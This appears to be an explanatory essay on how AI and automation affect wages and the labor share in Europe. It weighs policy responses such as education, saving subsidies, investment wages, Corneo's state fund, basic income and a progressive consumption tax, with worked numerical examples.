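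The wage premium for graduates can shrink while workers' total pay falls. When AI is worth as much as robots in the simulation, the wage formulas imply that low-skilled workers earn about 8% more than before and graduates about 12% less. Output rises by about 18%, but workers' combined earnings fall by about 3%. The pay gap between workers therefore narrows while the labor share falls. The 2018 paper described this outcome as a risk of training more graduates, but in the simulation AI causes it without any additional education.

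### Evidence from European regions

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini looked for this effect on the labor share in a study of European regions, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025. Each doubling of AI innovation in a region goes with a labor share 0.5% to 1.6% lower, according to BlueSky Education's press release, *AI benefits capital owners more than workers*. These are percentages of the share itself, so if workers receive 60% of a region's income, a doubling would lower that to between about 59% and 59.7%.

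The effect comes mainly from worse pay and employment for high-skilled workers. Medium-skilled workers lose as well. Low-skilled workers also earn less, but they may find slightly more jobs, because AI can't easily do some of their work. These results fit the idea that AI competes with graduates, though they are less encouraging than the simulation, in which low-skilled wages rise.

So far AI innovation explains only a small fall in the labor share, at most 0.31 percentage points since 2000, or 31 cents out of every €100 of income. Each doubling of AI innovation, however, has an effect at least as large as the one Prettner and his Slovak colleagues found for robots, and possibly three times as large. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts robots in use and the other counts innovation. A region can invent AI that firms elsewhere use, or use AI heavily without inventing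 any, so regional innovation is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on local workers. Most of the period since 2000 also came before ChatGPT, so the estimates barely cover systems that can write a report or a program on request.

### What is left of the advice

Software development is now the weakest recommendation on the 2018 list. By late 2026, AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2023, Bloom and colleagues already listed coding, diagnosing diseases and developing drugs among the tasks AI was taking over. Some people will still need to understand software to decide what to build and to check the results. That supports teaching programming as part of other subjects, but it gives little reason to steer large numbers of young people into it as a safe career. Natural science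 has a similar problem because AI does a growing share of research, although people still have to run the laboratory experiments.

Teaching and care look better because much of the work requires a person in the room, and aging countries will need more carers. Training can fill these vacancies, but the difficulty in the 2018 footnote remains. These jobs often pay badly, and pay could fall further if people who lose office work move into them, unless governments or insurers spend more on care.

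Learning how to adapt remains the soundest advice, because it never depended on knowing which skills would last. But it has become harder to follow, because a degree takes three years or more and the tasks it prepares someone for can change before they graduate. Short courses during working life seem more promising than a single long education at the start, but none of Prettner's models includes such courses, so we can't use the models to estimate how many displaced workers they could help.

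In 2018 Prettner and colleagues wrote that education could not and should not stop automation, and would soften only part of the harm. The case for policies beyond education is stronger now that graduates are also exposed to automation, and Prettner has recently said that education alone is unlikely to be enough.

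## Sharing capital income, social insurance and the tax base

Education can narrow the pay gap between workers, but it can't give them a larger share of the income from robots and software. In 2018 Geiger and colleagues suggested that the key to limiting inequality might be for far more people to receive capital income, such as dividends, interest and profits. Getting capital to people who have little or none is difficult. Geiger and colleagues considered subsidized saving, wages paid in shares and a state investment fund, but had doubts about all three.

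### Saving subsidies and wages paid in shares

Governments already subsidize saving, but a bigger subsidy would mostly reach people who already have capital, since households with low incomes save little, perhaps because rent and food leave nothing over. Germany's experience gives another reason for doubt. Since a reform in 2001, the government has subsidized private pension contracts known as Riester contracts. The Berlin economist Giacomo Corneo reports in *Öffentliches Kapital* ("Public Capital") that many savers moved existing savings into these contracts and saved hardly any more than before. The subsidy cost the state almost €3 billion a year, and a good part of it went to the providers in higher fees.

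Prettner and colleagues think the right policy depends on why people save so little. If their incomes are too low, the obvious answer is to redistribute income directly, as a progressive income tax already does. If they are impatient, the state has a reason to step in only when it harms their own interests, which is hard to prove. One possibility is that workers don't foresee how far automation will reduce their pay.

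Under an investment wage, the employer pays part of the wage in company shares, so even workers who can't or don't save build up capital. A worker who receives €1,500 in shares every year would own €30,000 of the company after 20 years, before any gains or dividends. If the company then went bankrupt, she would lose both her job and these savings. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the scheme leaves out the unemployed and people who work for charities or the state. In a footnote, they suggest that public employers could pay in units of a broad investment fund. Private employers could do the same so that workers' savings wouldn't depend on one firm, but the scheme would still exclude the unemployed.

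Workers might also sell the shares and spend the money, or save less elsewhere, so that their total wealth hardly changes. A minimum holding period would prevent quick sales. The evidence on saving less elsewhere, cited in the 2018 papers' footnotes, is fairly reassuring. When American pension plans began to enroll workers unless they opted out, saving in those plans rose a lot, and Danish data suggest that people don't fully offset such increases.

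A more serious problem may be that some firms that gain most from new technology employ very few people. Prettner and colleagues mention WhatsApp, which had about 50 employees when Facebook bought it. Its market value was €14 billion, as much as Lufthansa and the construction company Hochtief together. They use the example to show that new products create few jobs, but it also counts against investment wages, because paying WhatsApp's staff in shares would have spread its gains among only about 50 people.

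### A state fund that pays everyone

Corneo proposes that the state borrow money, invest it in shares around the world, and pay what remains after interest to all citizens as an equal social dividend, whether or not they have a job. He prefers this to taxing capital heavily. Piketty wants taxes to bring the return on capital down to the growth rate of the economy, and Corneo calculates that cutting a return of 7.5% to 1.5% would require an 80% tax. He expects such a rate to wreck investment and drive capital abroad. If the state owns part of the capital, it can distribute the returns on that part without taxing the returns of private owners.

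Geiger and colleagues call this an interesting idea. They estimate that a fund worth 30% to 50% of GDP would pay a dividend of around €1,000 per person a year in Germany. With GDP of about €40,000 per person, the fund would hold €12,000 to €20,000 for each citizen. To pay out €1,000, the larger fund would have to earn 5% a year after interest and the smaller one 8.3%.

| Net return after interest | Yearly dividend, fund of 30% of GDP | Yearly dividend, fund of 50% of GDP |
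|---|---|---|
| 2% | €240 | €400 |
| 3% | €360 | €600 |
| 5% | €600 | €1,000 |
| 7% | €840 | €1,400 |

Corneo's own figures are near the bottom right of the table. In *Öffentliches Kapital* he assumes a fund worth half of GDP and a return of 7%, with the whole return available for the dividend. This gave about €1,300 a year at the time. The dividend would be tax-free, and the state wouldn't deduct it from other benefits. He estimates that it would reduce Germany's poverty rate by about a quarter, even after allowing for the rise in the poverty line that the dividend would cause.

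A net return of 7% requires the state to borrow at almost no interest. Corneo (2022), in *Progressive Sovereign Wealth Funds*, says that a country with a top credit rating could do so, but he wrote in February 2022, a few months before the European Central Bank began raising interest rates. Even when interest rates were low, a plan for a German citizens' fund, which the ifo Institute (2019) published together with a proposal by Corneo, assumed that shares earn only two or three percentage points more than the state pays on its debt. At that margin, even the larger fund would pay €400 to €600 a year. The figure of €1,000 therefore looks optimistic, and for a fund of 30% of GDP it looks unattainable.

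Corneo concedes that the state fund would achieve nothing if markets were perfect and savers rational. People would realize that they now owned shares through the state and would sell some of their own to get back to the risk they wanted. But only about a fifth of German households own any shares, even indirectly. Many of the others stay out of the stock market because learning about it takes effort, or because they fear losses or distrust financial advisers. In his model, workers never buy shares, and the fund gives them part of the higher return they have been missing. It raises the expected lifetime welfare of both workers and savers.

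In the basic version of that model, technology fixes the returns on safe and risky investments, so the fund can grow without affecting them. Geiger and colleagues doubt this, warning that the gap between the two returns could shrink if other large countries set up similar funds. Corneo accepts that state borrowing may push up interest rates. The government would then pay more on its existing debt, and he would cover the cost by taxing savers on the extra interest they receive. So the fund may still need a tax on capital, though a much smaller one than Piketty's.

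Citizens would also bear the risk. If share prices fell by 30%, a fund worth half of GDP would lose €6,000 per person, or six years of dividends at €1,000 a year, and the state would still owe everything it had borrowed. Corneo's result is about expected welfare and allows for people's dislike of risk, but it might be of little help to a government that had to defend the fund during a crash.

Geiger and colleagues don't think the dividend could offset the whole effect of automation on inequality, even if all goes well. A payment of €1,000 is 2.5% of GDP per person, so it replaces what the average person loses when the labor share falls by 2.5 percentage points and output stays the same. That would easily cover the effect that Prettner, Minniti and Venturini found for AI innovation in European regions since 2000, which comes to at most €125 a year by the same calculation. But a fall of ten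 points would cost the average person €4,000. The fund also takes time to build. Corneo thinks it could realistically reach half of GDP in 15 to 20 years, so it can't do much for people who lose their jobs before then.

### Social insurance or a basic income

For those people, Prettner and colleagues want good unemployment insurance and a means-tested minimum income, which tops up the incomes of people who have too little to live on. They hope these benefits will keep families from falling into poverty they can't escape on their own.

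Geiger and colleagues reject an unconditional basic income, an equal payment to everyone with no test of need, because its supporters usually want it to replace all social insurance. A person who needs nursing care or has a severe disability may need several times the basic income to survive. If the state kept special benefits for such cases, it would also have to keep the offices that check who qualifies, and it would lose the promised saving in bureaucracy. They add that nobody has made clear how to pay for a basic income. They also think that work may give people a sense of purpose, in which case subsidizing jobs could do more good than paying people whether or not they work.

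The argument about hardship is convincing against a basic income that fully replaces existing benefits, but some proposals leave those benefits in place. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs makes one in Social Europe's *The Euro-Dividend*. Every legal resident of the European Union, or at least of the countries that use or have promised to adopt the euro, would receive a modest payment. People could add wages, capital income and social benefits to it, so a disabled person would lose nothing. The amount could vary with the local cost of living and be higher for the elderly.

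Van Parijs would pay for it with value-added tax (VAT), which takes a larger part of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. That is less of a problem when everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose one person spends €15,000 a year and another €45,000, and both pay a 10% tax on their spending. The tax raises €6,000, and each gets €3,000 back. Overall, the first person gains €1,500 and the second loses €1,500.

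Corneo's social dividend is also a small unconditional basic income that leaves other benefits alone, and Geiger and colleagues like it partly for that reason. Their real objections are to abolishing social insurance and to the cost of a payment large enough to live on. The objection to cost is strong, because a basic income of €1,000 a month would take 30% of GDP in a country with a GDP of €40,000 per person. A state fund earning a net 5% a year would have to be worth six times GDP to pay for it. Corneo doesn't expect his dividend to provide a subsistence income.

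The means-tested alternative is much cheaper, but it can discourage work. Suppose the state guarantees €12,000 a year and cuts the benefit by one euro for every euro earned. Someone who earns €8,000 from a part-time job then ends up with the same €12,000 as someone who doesn't work. The state can let people keep part of their earnings, but then the benefit costs more and goes to more people. The 2018 papers don't discuss this choice, which matters a good deal for a scheme meant to prevent poverty traps.

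### What is left to tax

In most countries, much of the money for social insurance comes from wages. In the earlier example with 50 workers and 50 robots, a 30% tax on wages would bring in 12.6 before the robots arrive and 10 afterwards. Revenue would drop from a fifth of output to a tenth, just when more people needed help. Taxing capital instead is difficult because capital can leave the country.

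Geiger and colleagues conclude that consumption is the one large tax base left. To avoid the unfairness of VAT, both 2018 papers suggest a progressive consumption tax, which the American economist Robert Frank had proposed ten years earlier. Taxpayers would report their savings at the end of the year, and the tax office would subtract these from their income and tax the rest at rates that rise with the amount.

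Suppose, for illustration, that the first €20,000 is untaxed, the next €30,000 is taxed at 20%, and everything above that is taxed at 50%. The table compares this with a flat 20% tax on the same base, which works roughly like VAT.

| | Low earner | High earner who saves | High earner who spends it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Savings | €0 | €40,000 | €0 |
| Income minus savings | €30,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |
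| Flat tax | €6,000 (20% of income) | €12,000 (12%) | €20,000 (20%) |
| Progressive tax | €2,000 (7%) | €11,000 (11%) | €31,000 (31%) |

The flat tax takes a larger part of the low earner's income than of the saver's, and the progressive tax reverses this. Because savings are exempt, the tax should discourage investment less than an income tax. It would also treat money earned from work and from robots the same way, so a falling labor share wouldn't erode its base as it does that of a wage tax.

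Prettner and colleagues also expect that people would no longer want to hide wealth in tax havens. If the high earner who saves sent €10,000 of her €40,000 in savings to a secret account, she could declare only €30,000 of savings, and her tax would go up by €5,000. This works as long as the tax office knows her income. Someone who hid the income as well would still escape the tax, so the claim of "eliminating" the incentive is too strong.

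A bigger worry is that the tax could let wealth become even more concentrated, even though it would narrow differences in consumption. The people who receive most of the income from automation also save a lot of it, and the tax does not apply to those savings. The high earner who saves invests €40,000 a year, while the low earner invests nothing. Geiger and colleagues themselves regard the ownership of robots as the decisive question. A government would probably need an inheritance tax, or something like Corneo's fund, as well.

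Geiger and colleagues doubt that any country could easily introduce such a tax, since it would mean rebuilding much of the tax system. They suggest extending existing taxes instead, for example by raising those on goods that mainly rich people buy, such as the motor vehicle tax, which could also discourage pollution. This would be much easier, but it is a poor substitute, because a tax on expensive cars doesn't fall on someone who spends the same money on travel or art, and it can't vary with a person's total spending.

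### Since 2018

Prettner returned to these questions with David Bloom in their 2020 book *Automation and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*. In its last chapter, *Peering into the future*, they sum up the measures on which they think many economists and policymakers could agree. They list education first, then social protection for people who lose out to machines, and then ways to let people with low incomes benefit from automation, such as giving employees a stake in the future earnings of highly profitable firms. The summary therefore still includes the idea behind the investment wage, but it mentions neither a state fund nor a basic income.

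Prettner and Bloom give more attention than before to how inequality persists. Poor parents can't pay for a good education for their children, and in countries where they lack health insurance, one serious illness can ruin them. In the United States, a 50-year-old in the poorest fifth of the population has a 29% chance of reaching 85, compared with 72% in the richest fifth. Prettner and Bloom also cite research showing that American laws are much more likely to pass when the top tenth of earners support them. They fear that people who feel ignored will cast "anger votes" for extreme candidates or for measures such as Brexit, which often hurt those voters. The political influence of high earners is also a practical obstacle to everything Prettner recommends, because they would have to pay for it.

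The book approaches taxes differently from the 2018 papers. Prettner and Bloom want to pay for social security and redistribution in ways that change people's choices as little as possible. They suggest taxing harmful activities, an idea that Prettner and eight co-authors applied to carbon emissions three years later. They also suggest heavier taxes on groups and sectors with an inelastic tax base, where people change their behavior little when taxes rise. Such taxes do less harm to the economy, but they can be unfair. An investor can move her money abroad, while a nurse with children at the local school mostly can't leave, so the burden may well fall on the nurse. The government would have to give a lot of the money back to people like her for the policy to reduce inequality.

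In his recent interview with the University of Economics in Bratislava, Prettner sets out what a solution must achieve without specifying a method. He calls for "tax systems that remain viable when the labor income share declines" and for social security that is "robust to changes in the structure of employment". He doesn't mention the state fund, the investment wage, a basic income or the consumption tax. He also doesn't appear to have discussed the fund or the investment wage in the German-language press since 2023.

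Among the older proposals, unemployment insurance that depends on payroll contributions fails both of Prettner's requirements, because its revenue falls with the labor share and it often leaves out the self-employed and people who have never had a steady job. A minimum income funded by a progressive consumption tax would meet both, at least in principle. Prettner and his co-authors already had both parts of this policy in 2018, but they haven't worked out what tax rates it would need or how large a fall in the labor share it could withstand.
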